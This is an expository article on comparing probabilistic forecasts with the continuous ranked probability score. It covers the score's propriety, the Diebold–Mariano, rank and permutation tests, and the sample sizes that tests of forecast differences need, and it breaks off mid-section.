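# Statistical power of tests that compare probabilistic forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, and the effect of score weighting in small samples

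## Probabilistic forecasts, the CRPS and the vocabulary of testing

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far a forecast, given as a full probability distribution, was from the observed outcome. Lower scores are better. Meteorologists use it to compare weather models, and economists and energy forecasters use it to evaluate forecasts of inflation, electricity prices and wind power. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, call it the most commonly used score for probabilistic forecasts of real-valued outcomes.

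People mostly compute the CRPS to compare forecasters. If A and B have issued forecasts for the same past outcomes and B's average score is lower, B may be the better forecaster or may have been lucky. A significance test is the standard way to decide between these explanations, but with tens or even hundreds of outcomes it often cannot distinguish them. Some analysts also weight the score towards the outcomes they care about most, such as floods or market crashes, and this changes what the test can detect.

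### Why a distribution needs its own score

A point forecast is a single number, such as 21 °C for tomorrow's temperature. A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over every value the outcome could take. For example, a normal distribution with mean 21 °C and standard deviation 4 °C gives about a 16% chance of a temperature above 25 °C. We can score a point forecast by subtracting it from the outcome. A probabilistic forecast is harder to score because we observe only one outcome and never the distribution it came from.

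Checking whether the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, a property called calibration, is not enough either. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe a forecaster who predicts Seattle's maximum temperature on Independence Day from the historical record of that date. Over the years the forecasts will be calibrated, but they are the same every year and lack sharpness, meaning that they do not concentrate on a narrow range. A scoring rule, a function that turns a forecast and an outcome into a single penalty, has to take account of both calibration and sharpness.

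### Three ways to write the CRPS

Write F(x) for the probability that a forecast gives to an outcome of x or less. After the outcome y has arrived, the ideal F is a step: 0 at every value below y, and 1 from y upwards. The CRPS is the squared gap between F and that step, summed over all values x:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At any one threshold, say 25 °C, the squared gap is the Brier score, the usual penalty for a yes-or-no forecast: the square of the stated probability minus 1 if the event happened, or minus 0 if it did not. So the CRPS adds up the Brier scores of the forecasts "x degrees or less" for every x, all with equal weight. (The weighted scores of later sections give up the equal weight.)

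The second form uses two independent random draws, X and X′, from the forecast distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

E stands for the average over draws. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second term, which is subtracted, is half the average distance between two draws from the forecast and measures its spread. If the forecast is a single number, the two draws are equal, so the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error |x − y|. Gneiting and Raftery note that the CRPS therefore generalises the absolute error, which allows direct comparison of probabilistic and single-number forecasts, and that it has the same units as the outcome. For example, a score of 1.3 for a temperature forecast is 1.3 degrees.

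This form also suits forecasts that exist only as a sample, such as the ensembles that weather centres produce by running their models many times from slightly different starting points. The averages are then taken over the M members of the ensemble, and two versions are in use. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, divide the sum of all pairwise distances by 2M². Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, divide it by 2M(M − 1), which gives an unbiased estimate of the score of the distribution behind the sample. With ten members, the second version makes the spread term 11% larger. The first version penalises smaller ensembles more, so an analyst who compares a ten-member ensemble with a fifty-member one should choose a version beforehand.

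The third form works with quantiles. Let Q(α) be the value that the outcome stays below with probability α according to the forecast, so that Q(0.9) is the forecast's 90% quantile. Then, as *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on prediction from tables of data, writes it,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ 2ρ_α(y − Q(α)) dα, for α from 0 to 1,

where ρ_α(u) equals αu if u is positive and (1 − α)|u| if u is negative. At the 90% quantile, an outcome one degree too high costs nine times as much as an outcome one degree too low, which is reasonable for a value that the outcome should rarely exceed. The factor 2 is easy to lose. Arnold and colleagues print the formula without it, and a point forecast shows that it belongs there: all the quantiles then equal x, and without the 2 the integral comes to half the absolute error.

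### Scoring two normal forecasts

For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s the integral has a closed form. With z = (y − m)/s, and Φ and φ for the standard normal distribution function and density,

CRPS = s [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

(Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign, so that higher scores are better.) Suppose A forecasts tomorrow's maximum temperature as normal with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, B forecasts it as normal with mean 21 °C and standard deviation 4 °C, and the observed maximum is 23 °C. For A, z is 1.5 and the bracket is 0.994, so the score is 1.989 °C. For B, z is 0.5 and the bracket is 0.331, so the score is 1.326 °C. The score difference d is always A's score minus B's. Here it is 0.663 °C, which is positive, so B did better on this day.

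The expected-distance form of the score shows why B did better. Draws from B's forecast lie on average 3.58 degrees from the outcome, compared with 3.12 for A's, but the score then subtracts 2.26 for spread from B and only 1.13 from A. B's wider spread helped because the day was three degrees warmer than A's central forecast.

### Propriety and the expected loss

The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, so on average forecasters get their best score by reporting the distribution they believe. They therefore cannot expect to gain by overstating their uncertainty, even though the score subtracts a term for spread. A rule is strictly proper if any other report scores worse on average, and the CRPS is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean.

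Reasonable-looking scoring rules can reward dishonest forecasts. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016), a set of course notes from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.4, where the penalty is the distance between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The honest forecast of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, but a forecast of 0 has an expected penalty of only 0.40, so a forecaster who knows the true probability does better by not reporting it. The Brier score fixes this by squaring the distance, which gives the honest forecast an expected penalty of 0.24 and leaves the forecast of 0 at 0.40.

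The same thing happens to the CRPS without its spread term. Suppose the truth is a normal distribution with mean 21 and standard deviation 3. Under E|X − y| alone, forecasting that distribution gives an average score of 3.39 degrees, which is worse than the 2.39 from forecasting only the number 21. With the spread term included, the true distribution scores 1.69 and the single number still scores 2.39.

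How much a wrong forecast costs has an exact answer. Call the true distribution function G, and look at a single threshold x. The outcome falls at or below x with probability G(x), and the squared gap is then (F(x) − 1)²; otherwise it is F(x)². The expected squared gap is therefore

G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = F² − 2FG + G = (F − G)² + G(1 − G),

with every function taken at x. Summing over all x gives

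E CRPS(F, Y) = ∫ (F − G)² dx + ∫ G(1 − G) dx.

The second integral does not depend on the forecast. It is the expected score of the true distribution G, which is the lowest expected score any forecast can have. The first integral is the increase in expected score from forecasting F when the truth is G. It is never negative and is zero only when F equals G, which proves propriety. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls it the Cramér distance.

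If the truth on such days is normal with mean 21 and standard deviation 3, we can calculate how good A and B really are. For normal distributions this needs no numerical integration, because the expected CRPS is also E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′|, with Y a draw from the truth, a formula that *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) sets out. The expected CRPS is 1.858 degrees for A, 1.733 for B and 1.693 for the true distribution. Relative to the true distribution, A's expected loss is therefore 0.166 and B's is 0.040. The mean of d over many such days, written δ from here on, is 0.126.

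That is small compared with the values of d on individual days. At 23 °C, d was 0.663; had the day reached only 20 °C, it would have been −0.567. Most of each forecaster's score is unavoidable, and the advantage that a test has to detect is about 7% of the total.

The identity also implies that two forecasts have the same expected CRPS if their distribution functions lie at the same squared distance from the true one, a result that *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) states as a proposition. For example, a forecaster who is always one degree too warm and one who is always one degree too cold, both with the right spread, have the same expected score.

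### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the CRPS is the logarithmic score, −log f(y), where f is the forecast density, which is also strictly proper. Its expected loss relative to forecasting the true distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard information-theoretic measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising the logarithmic score over past data is the same as fitting a model by maximum likelihood.

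The logarithmic score is local, meaning that it depends only on the density at the value that occurred and gives no credit for probability placed nearby. The CRPS is sensitive to distance, so it rewards probability close to the outcome. The logarithmic score also requires a density, which is awkward for rainfall because a forecast assigns positive probability to exactly zero. The two scores also react differently to surprises, as shown here for the forecasts of A (mean 20, standard deviation 2) and B (mean 21, standard deviation 4) at three possible outcomes.

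| Outcome | CRPS of A | CRPS of B | Difference | Log score of A | Log score of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.467 | 1.034 | −0.567 | 1.612 | 2.336 | −0.724 |
| 23 °C | 1.989 | 1.326 | 0.663 | 2.737 | 2.430 | 0.307 |
| 30 °C | 8.872 | 6.777 | 2.095 | 14.112 | 4.836 | 9.276 |

Far from the centre of a normal forecast, the CRPS grows by about one degree for each degree of distance, while the logarithmic score grows with the square of the distance. At 30 °C, the difference of 9.276 between the logarithmic scores means that B's density at the outcome was more than 10,000 times A's. One such day can outweigh dozens of ordinary days.

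The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasters, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that even infinite data would not remove the disagreement. If the true distribution again has mean 21 and standard deviation 3, an overconfident forecaster might have the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.5, while a biased one has the right standard deviation but a mean of 22.5. The overconfident forecaster is better by the CRPS, with an expected loss of 0.137 against 0.209, but the biased forecaster is better by the logarithmic score, with 0.125 against 0.807. Both rankings are correct for their own score, so "better" in a test on CRPS differences always means better by the CRPS.

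### The vocabulary of testing

A forecast case is one outcome together with the forecasts that A and B issued for it. The case is out-of-sample if neither forecaster used the outcome to build or tune their forecast. Only out-of-sample cases count as evidence, because cases used for fitting favour whoever fitted them most closely. Both forecasters must also be scored on the same cases. Gneiting and Raftery warn that averaging scores over different sets of situations mixes up a forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the situations.

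The n cases yield n values of d. The null hypothesis is that δ, the mean of the distribution these values come from, is zero, so neither forecaster has the lower CRPS over the long run. It can hold even when both forecasts are wrong, as the too-warm and too-cold pair shows. The Diebold–Mariano test, the subject of the next section, divides the average of d by an estimate of its standard error and rejects the null hypothesis if the result is too far from zero. A two-sided test can reject in favour of either forecaster.

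The significance level is the false alarm rate the analyst accepts beforehand, usually 5%. The size of the test is its actual false alarm rate when the two forecasters are equally good. The level and the size should match, but the usual tests rely on approximations that hold for large n, so in a small sample a nominal 5% test may have a size of 3% or 8%.

Power is how often the test rejects in favour of the forecaster that is actually better. It depends on how much better that forecaster is, so a power figure can't be interpreted without its δ. If power is only 20%, the test would miss B's advantage four times out of five, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence that B has no advantage.

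A test can also make a wrong-direction rejection, in which it favours the worse forecaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, count these rejections separately when they measure power. In one of their experiments, the outcomes come from a standard normal distribution, and the test compares that distribution with a heavier-tailed competitor over 10,000 simulated samples. They count rejections in favour of the normal distribution as true power and rejections in favour of the competitor as misguided. Adding the two together would overstate the test's ability to identify the better forecaster, especially where that ability is weakest. If two forecasters, A and B, are equally good, a two-sided 5% test with the correct size and a symmetric statistic favours each of them 2.5% of the time. If B is very slightly better, the test favours B a little more often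 than that and A a little less often, so nearly half of its significant results still favour A.

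## The Diebold–Mariano test on CRPS differences

In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for comparing two forecasters under any measure of loss. With the CRPS as the loss, it tests whether the mean score difference δ is zero. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey of probabilistic forecasting, still call it the standard approach for comparing forecasting methods in pairs. If the cases are independent, so that the score difference on one day carries no information about the next, the test is almost the same as the paired t-test of introductory statistics. (Correlated cases need a different standard error.)

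### The calculation

1. Compute the CRPS of both forecasters on each of the n cases, and subtract B's score from A's to get n values of d.
2. Average these values. A positive average, written d̄, favours B.
3. Compute the sample standard deviation s of the n differences, which estimates σ, and divide it by √n. The result is the standard error, which measures how much d̄ would typically vary from one sample of n cases to another.
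4. Divide the average by its standard error: t = d̄ / (s/√n).
5. Reject the null hypothesis if t is further from zero than a critical value.

If δ is zero and n is large, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the critical value for a two-sided 5% test is 1.96. In a small sample s is uncertain, so the critical value usually comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives 2.02 for 40 cases and 2.26 for 10.

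*Exact Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy* (Luger, 2004) gives Diebold and Mariano's variance estimate as the sum of squared deviations divided by n, whereas s² divides it by n − 1. This makes their statistic 5% larger at n = 10. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's small-sample correction multiplies the statistic by a factor that equals √((n − 1)/n) for one-step-ahead forecasts, and uses Student's t distribution. The factor exactly cancels the difference, so for independent one-step cases the corrected Diebold–Mariano test is the paired t-test.

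The √n is also easy to omit. *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2022) applies the test to the CRPS of day-ahead electricity price forecasts, and its appendix describes the denominator as the sample standard deviation. With 160 cases, following that wording literally would make the statistic 12.6 times too small.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B have forecast the temperature on 40 independent days. B's CRPS was lower by 0.05 degrees on average, and the daily differences had a standard deviation of 0.25 degrees. The table also shows the test result for the same average and standard deviation over 160 days.

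| | 40 days | 160 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference d̄ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation s | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard error s/√n | 0.0395 | 0.0198 |
| t | 1.26 | 2.53 |
| p-value (two-sided) | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 95% confidence interval for δ | −0.03 to 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, if δ were zero. With 40 days, two equally good forecasters would produce a gap this large about one time in five. With 160 days, the same gap has half the standard error and twice the t, so they would produce it about one time in a hundred, and the test rejects δ = 0 in favour of B.

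The confidence interval for 40 days includes zero, but it also includes an advantage for B more than twice as large as the observed one. A test on 40 cases would usually fail to detect a true advantage of 0.05 degrees.

### What the null hypothesis covers

The null hypothesis of equal expected CRPS can hold when both forecasts are wrong, as the too-warm and too-cold pair showed. Strähl and Ziegel, who develop tests of whether a forecast is optimal, point out that proper scoring rules can only be used to compare forecasts.

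Two forecasters can also have different scores even when each makes ideal use of what they know. In one of the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the outcome varies around a mean that changes from case to case. One forecaster knows the current mean and forecasts the correct distribution around it. Another knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes and forecasts that every time. Their mean CRPS values are 0.46 and 0.57. With enough cases, a Diebold–Mariano test will reject here, and it should, because the better-informed forecast is more useful.

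Two forecasters can also have equal expected scores over the long run but large, predictable differences on particular occasions. Suppose B's expected CRPS is 0.2 degrees lower than A's in summer and 0.2 degrees higher in winter, with as many winter as summer cases. Then δ is zero, but anyone who knows the date can pick the better forecaster. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, developed tests for this situation, with the null hypothesis that the expected score difference is zero given everything known when the forecasts are made, so nobody could predict which forecast will do better.

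To test the null hypothesis, the analyst chooses quantities that are known at forecast time, such as the constant 1 and an indicator for winter. The analyst then multiplies each CRPS difference d by each quantity and averages the products separately for each one. These averages should all be near zero if the null hypothesis holds. A single statistic combines them, and its critical value comes from a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are quantities. If the constant is the only quantity, the procedure is essentially the Diebold–Mariano test.

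The choice of conditioning quantities matters in a small sample. In the working-paper version, Giacomini and White (2003) warn that leaving out a relevant quantity can leave the test with little or no power, while adding irrelevant ones reduces its power. They also show that the conditional null hypothesis is demanding, since under squared error it holds only if the two forecasts are identical or the true conditional mean lies exactly halfway between them. For the CRPS, the expected-loss identity similarly implies that the two forecast distribution functions must be at the same squared distance from the true one on every occasion.

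Giacomini and White also distinguish a forecasting model from a forecasting method, which includes how the forecaster estimates the model's parameters and from how much data. A large model of the correct form can forecast worse than a simple, wrong one if there are too few data to estimate its parameters well. The Diebold–Mariano test on a record of issued forecasts compares the methods, so a significant result in favor of B does not show that B's model is closer to the truth.

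### Why the scores must be paired

The test uses the standard deviation of the differences, which is usually much smaller than the standard deviations of the scores themselves. The variance of d is

Var(d) = Var(CRPS of A) + Var(CRPS of B) − 2 Cov(CRPS of A, CRPS of B).

Both forecasters tend to score badly on unusual days and well on ordinary ones, so their scores have a large covariance and most of the variation cancels in the difference.

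In the previous section's example, numerical integration gives a standard deviation of 1.54 degrees for the daily score of A's narrow forecast and 1.02 degrees for that of B's wide one. The two scores have a correlation of 0.89, so the standard deviation of d is 0.78 degrees. If an analyst scored A on one set of days and B on a different set, the scores would be uncorrelated and the corresponding standard deviation would be 1.85 degrees. The analyst would need 5.6 times as many days to get the same standard error.

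An analyst who scores both forecasters on the same days can still lose the benefit of doing so by applying a test for independent samples to the two lists of scores. DelSole explains in lecture slides on seasonal climate forecasts that common tests for differences in skill ignore the correlation between the errors of competing forecasts, and so find real differences insignificant. DelSole adds that some model improvements may have gone undetected as a result.

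### The sign test and the signed-rank test

A few extreme days can dominate both the average and the standard deviation in the t statistic. Rank-based tests limit the influence of such days. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, describe two that work on score differences. The sign test counts the cases with positive d. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the cases by the absolute value of d, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest, and sums the ranks of the cases with positive d. Under the null hypothesis, this sum has mean n(n + 1)/4 and variance n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24. Both tests have exact critical values for independent cases in samples of any size, whatever the distribution of d.

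The null hypothesis of the sign test, however, is that the median of d is zero, so that each forecaster is equally likely to win a given case. The null hypothesis of the signed-rank test is that d is distributed symmetrically around zero. Neither is equivalent to equal expected scores. If d is symmetric, its mean and median coincide and all these tests address the same question. Diebold and Lopez note that symmetry holds if, for example, the two loss distributions differ only by a shift, and that analysts should check it in the data.

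CRPS differences between a narrow forecast and a wide one are often skewed. In the example with A and B, A has the lower score whenever the temperature is between 14.0 °C and 21.6 °C, which happens on 57% of days. The median of d is −0.17 degrees, but its mean is +0.126 because A scores much worse than B on hot days, so B has the better expected CRPS. Given enough days, the sign test would favor A and the Diebold–Mariano test would favor B. The signed-rank test would favor B very slightly, since it depends on how often the sum of d over two randomly chosen days is positive, which is about 53% of the time here.

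Skewness can also make the signed-rank test reject when the expected scores are equal. Suppose d follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, shifted down by 1 so that its mean is zero. A wins 63% of the cases by small margins, and B wins the rest by margins that are sometimes much larger. With 160 cases, the rank sum lies on average 2.07 standard deviations below its mean under the null hypothesis, so a two-sided 5% test rejects in favour of A in about half of all samples. The test is right to reject symmetry, but it would be wrong to conclude that A has the lower mean CRPS. The signed-rank test works well when d is symmetric with heavy tails but is a poor choice when the two forecasts have very different spreads.

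### Permutation tests

A permutation test still uses the mean difference as its statistic but does not assume that t follows a normal or Student distribution. If the labels A and B are interchangeable, each day's two scores were equally likely to occur the other way round, and swapping them only changes the sign of that day's d. The analyst can therefore compute the mean for every pattern of signs and see how extreme the observed mean is among them.

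Döhrn (2019), in *Comparing Forecast Accuracy in Small Samples*, illustrates this with two forecasters over five years. Their absolute errors, which are the CRPS values of single-number forecasts, are 0.4, 3, 2, 0.4 and 0.1 for one forecaster and 0.8, 3.9, 1.7, 0.8 and 0.3 for the other. The differences are −0.4, −0.9, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, with mean −0.32. The two forecasters' errors can be swapped within years in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and three of these, including the original, give a mean of −0.32 or lower. The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/32, or 9.4%, and the two-sided one is 18.8%, compared with 17% from the paired t-test. The smallest possible two-sided p-value with five cases is 2/32, or 6.3%, so a two-sided 5% permutation test needs at least six cases to be able to reject.

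With 40 cases there are about 1.1 trillion patterns, so analysts draw a few thousand of them at random. In the worked example above, the permutation p-value would be about 0.21 for 40 days and 0.013 for 160, very close to the t-test p-values.

The permutation test's null hypothesis, as Luger shows, is that the two forecasters' errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if the forecasters are swapped. This implies equal expected scores and a symmetric distribution of d, so it is stronger than the null hypothesis of the Diebold–Mariano test. If it holds, the size of the permutation test is exactly the chosen level for any n. If the expected scores are equal but d is skewed, the size is no longer exact, but the error in size shrinks as n grows because the randomly signed means have nearly the same variance as d̄. In the exponential example with 160 cases, a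 permutation test on the mean would keep a size close to 5%, unlike the signed-rank test.

Evidence is mixed on whether permutation tests have more power than the Diebold–Mariano test. The permutation test did slightly better in Döhrn's simulations. Döhrn simulated normal errors for two forecasters, added a constant to one forecaster's errors, and recorded how large the constant had to be before a one-sided 5% test rejected 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 and eight cases, the constant had to be 1.4 for the Diebold–Mariano test and 1.3 for the permutation test on squared errors. With 14 cases, it had to be 1.1 and 1.0. When the constant was zero, the Diebold–Mariano test falsely rejected 7.0% to 7.7% of the time, and the permutation test 3.1% to 5.2%. In Luger's simulations, the exact tests had about the same power as the Diebold–Mariano test with its critical value adjusted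 to give the correct size.

The Diebold–Mariano test and the permutation test can disagree on real data. Döhrn compared spring forecasts of German economic growth by the International Monetary Fund and the European Commission for 2011 to 2018. The mean absolute error was 0.47 percentage points for the Fund and 0.32 for the Commission. The Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.12, and the permutation test gave 0.05. With only eight years of data, a conclusion that depends on the choice of test is weak evidence either way. An analyst who runs several tests at the 5% level and reports the one that rejects will reject a true null hypothesis more than 5% of the time.

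### A comparison on temperature forecasts

Möller and Grupe (2023), in *Investigating properties of statistical tests for comparing predictive performance*, first compared several such tests on two probabilistic temperature forecasts. They used different stations, lead times (how far ahead the forecast is) and standard measures of forecast quality. The tests mostly agreed, but the original Diebold–Mariano test with the CRPS gave the most consistent and reliable results overall. They then examined the size and power of the tests on simulated data, where they could control which forecaster was better. The original test was again the most reliable, with no noticeable inconsistency across the simulation settings.

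This is a good reason to use the original test as the default for temperature forecasts. Möller and Grupe's conference abstract gives no rejection rates or sample sizes, so it doesn't show how much better the test was than the alternatives or how small a sample it can handle. Temperature is also a favourable case, since its forecast errors are often close to normal. For rainfall, or for any comparison between forecasts of very different spread, a histogram of the score differences is worth checking before choosing a test.

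## Why small samples often fail to reject

In the worked example of the previous section, B beat A by 0.05 degrees over 40 days and the test did not reject. Suppose that 0.05 is B's true advantage and that the daily differences have a true standard deviation of 0.25 degrees. The test will reject in B's favour in only about 24% of samples of 40 days, and reaching 80% power would take about 196 days. Many comparisons are harder, because two good forecasts have nearly the same expected CRPS while their score difference varies a lot from day to day.

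### The sample-size formula

If the cases are independent, d̄ has mean δ and standard error σ/√n. Unless n is very small, the test statistic t is then approximately normal with mean √n·δ/σ and standard deviation 1. A two-sided 5% test rejects in favour of B when t exceeds 1.96, so

power ≈ Φ(√n·δ/σ − 1.96).

Apart from n, power depends only on δ/σ, the signal-to-noise ratio of the score difference. In the example this ratio is 0.2. With 40 cases, √n·δ/σ is 1.26 and the power is Φ(−0.70), or 24%. For 80% power the expression in brackets has to equal 0.84, because Φ(0.84) = 0.80. Solving for n gives

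n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 7.85 σ²/δ².

The test needs 196 cases when the ratio δ/σ is 0.2 and 785 when it is 0.1, since halving the ratio quadruples n. When the ratio is 0.5, it needs only 31, or 34 with the critical value from Student's t distribution. Raising the power to 90% requires about a third more cases, and a one-sided 5% test requires about a fifth fewer. For the narrow forecast A and the wide forecast B of the first section, δ was 0.126 degrees and σ was 0.78, so the ratio was 0.16 and the test would need about 300 days.

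With a ratio of 0.2, 96 cases give only 50% power, and 80% power takes twice as many. With 96 cases, an observed gap equal to the true gap is just significant, but the observed gap falls short of the true gap in about half of all samples.

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, found that an observed 20% improvement in the mean squared error of point forecasts usually needs more than 100 observations to be significant. Ashley simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasters and recorded how large the ratio of their mean squared errors had to be for significance at the 5% level. When the two forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and no correlation over time, the worse mean squared error had to be 1.69 times the better one with 10 cases, 1.27 times with 40 and 1.12 times with 160. When the two forecasters' errors were uncorrelated, the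 ratios were 3.18, 1.70 and 1.29. In one example, a time-series model of US stock price growth had an 8% lower mean squared error than a constant-growth forecast over 96 quarters, but the Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.22.

The formula doesn't use the outcomes, so an analyst can apply it before the forecasting period starts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends this kind of check for earthquakes, where data are especially scarce. In its example, the true probability of an event is 0.001 in each of 2,000 to 20,000 space-time bins, so the expected number of events is between 2 and 20. The paper plots how often a score would lead to a preference for either of two forecasts, for different numbers of bins.

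### Why the signal-to-noise ratio is small

Suppose the outcome has a standard normal distribution. B forecasts that distribution, and A forecasts one with the right spread but a mean that is too high by μ. All quantities are in units of the outcome's standard deviation, so for temperatures with a standard deviation of 3 °C, μ = 0.5 is a warm bias of 1.5 °C.

Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, give a formula for the expected CRPS of a normal forecast with any bias and any spread. For a standard normal outcome and a forecast with mean μ and standard deviation s, it becomes

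E CRPS = √((2 + 2s²)/π) · exp(−μ²/(2 + 2s²)) + μ·erf(μ/√(2 + 2s²)) − s/√π,

where erf(z) stands for 2Φ(√2·z) − 1. The correct forecast has μ = 0 and s = 1, and its expected score is 1/√π, or 0.564. Keeping s = 1 and expanding the formula for small μ gives A's expected loss relative to B:

δ ≈ μ²/(2√π) ≈ 0.282 μ².

The standard deviation of d follows from the slope of the score. For a forecast with standard deviation 1, the CRPS changes with the outcome at the rate 2Φ(z) − 1, where z is the distance of the outcome above the forecast mean. Raising the forecast mean by a small μ therefore changes the score by about −μ(2Φ(y) − 1). Since y comes from a standard normal distribution, Φ(y) is uniform between 0 and 1, and 2Φ(y) − 1 is uniform between −1 and 1. A uniform variable on that range has standard deviation 1/√3, so

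σ ≈ μ/√3 ≈ 0.577 μ.

The signal-to-noise ratio is then about 0.489μ, and the sample-size formula gives n ≈ 33/μ². If A is biased by half a standard deviation, about 130 cases are enough. If μ = 0.2, which is a bias of 0.6 °C in the temperature example, the test needs about 820 days, or more than two years.

A's bias helps on warm days and hurts by almost the same amount on cold days, so most of its daily effect cancels in the average. Only the much smaller term in μ² remains.

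The same calculation applies to a forecast with the right mean and the wrong spread. If A's standard deviation is 1 + ε, then δ ≈ 0.141ε² and σ ≈ 0.222ε, so n ≈ 19/ε². Detecting a 20% error in spread takes about 490 cases.

These approximations assume small errors, but they remain accurate for errors of practical size. At μ = 0.5, using the exact formula for δ and a more accurate σ changes the required sample size by only one or two cases. For a 20% error in the spread, the required sample size is about 510 cases if A is too wide and 460 if A is too narrow.

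For almost any small forecast error, the sample needed to detect it grows as the error shrinks. The true distribution has the lowest expected score, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so a small error raises the expected score by an amount proportional to the square of the error. The score on a single day changes in proportion to the error. Halving the error therefore divides the expected score difference δ by four but the standard deviation σ of the daily differences by only two, and the required sample becomes four times as large.

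### The CRPS against the logarithmic score

A test using the logarithmic score needs fewer cases in both examples. For the mean shift, the difference between the logarithmic scores is exactly μ²/2 − μy, which has mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ. For the spread error, the difference has a mean of about ε² and a standard deviation of about 1.41ε. The table gives the number of cases needed for 80% power in a two-sided 5% test when B is correct.

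| A's error | CRPS | Logarithmic score | CRPS, error of 0.2 | Logarithmic score, error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean off by μ standard deviations | 33/μ² | 31/μ² | 820 | 785 |
| Spread wrong by a fraction ε | 19/ε² | 16/ε² | 490 | 390 |

To reach the same power as a test on the logarithmic score, a test on the CRPS needs about 5% more cases when the forecast mean is wrong and about 24% more when the spread is wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Lerch and colleagues apply to forecast comparison, gives a theoretical basis for this advantage of the logarithmic score. The lemma covers tests that choose between two fully specified distributions, one of them true. The most powerful such test with a given false alarm rate uses the ratio of the probability densities that the two distributions assign to the whole sample. The logarithm of this ratio is the sum of the logarithmic score differences,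 so a Diebold–Mariano test on the logarithmic score uses the optimal statistic. It is slightly less powerful than the optimal test only because it has to estimate its critical value from the data.

The gap in power between tests on the CRPS and on the logarithmic score widens when the forecasts differ mainly in their tails, because the CRPS compares distribution functions and changing the tails moves a distribution function very little. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, simulated samples of 100 standard normal outcomes and compared the correct forecast with one that had too heavy a left tail. The Diebold–Mariano test favoured the correct forecast much more often with the logarithmic score than with the CRPS. They also compared two volatility models on 1,505 daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index. The models differed only in whether the shocks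 were assumed to be normal or Student's t, and the t statistic was 3.31 with the logarithmic score and 1.26 with the CRPS.

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured the loss of power for forecasts of many variables at once. They used 30 cases and a one-sided 5% test, and set the size of each forecasting error so that the logarithmic score had 80% power. The CRPS had 74% to 75% power when one variable had the wrong mean, 67% to 72% when one variable's spread was too large, and only 40% when it was too small. These figures average over problems with different numbers of variables. The scores were also computed from finite samples drawn from each forecast, which adds noise that the calculations for a single outcome leave out. The CRPS should therefore lose less power when an analyst scores one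 variable from its exact distribution.

Marcotte and colleagues also point out that machine-learning researchers compare forecasting models on few cases. Six common benchmark datasets each have 5 to 57 evaluation periods. With 7 periods, a two-sided test needs a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 1.06 for 80% power. Each period covers hundreds or thousands of series, and averaging over them can raise the ratio, but Marcotte and colleagues still judge the scores generally unreliable under these conditions. Researchers often have more data than they use. The electricity dataset, for example, has 5,790 time points, but researchers typically evaluate on 7.

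The CRPS test can be more powerful than the logarithmic-score test. In another experiment by Lerch and colleagues, with 100 cases, the outcomes came from a distribution with a heavy right tail. One forecaster issued a normal distribution, and the other issued an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. The mixture is the better forecast, and the CRPS test favoured it more often than the logarithmic-score test did. The difference between the logarithmic scores of these forecasts grows with the square of the outcome, which has infinite variance under the true distribution. A single extreme case can therefore inflate the estimated standard error as well as the mean. The CRPS difference levels off in the tail, so its variance is finite.

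Power is only one reason to choose a score. A user who cares about errors in degrees gains little from a more powerful test that measures something else.

### Two imperfect forecasters

In practice B is wrong too, and the required sample then depends on whether the two forecasters err in the same direction. Suppose A's mean is too high by 0.5 standard deviations and B's is too low by 0.4. Their expected losses are 0.282 × 0.25 and 0.282 × 0.16, so δ is only about 0.025. A warm day improves A's score and worsens B's, so the effects of the two biases on d add up instead of cancelling, and σ is about 0.9/√3, or 0.52. The signal-to-noise ratio δ/σ is therefore 0.049, and about 3,300 cases are needed, or nine years of independent daily forecasts.

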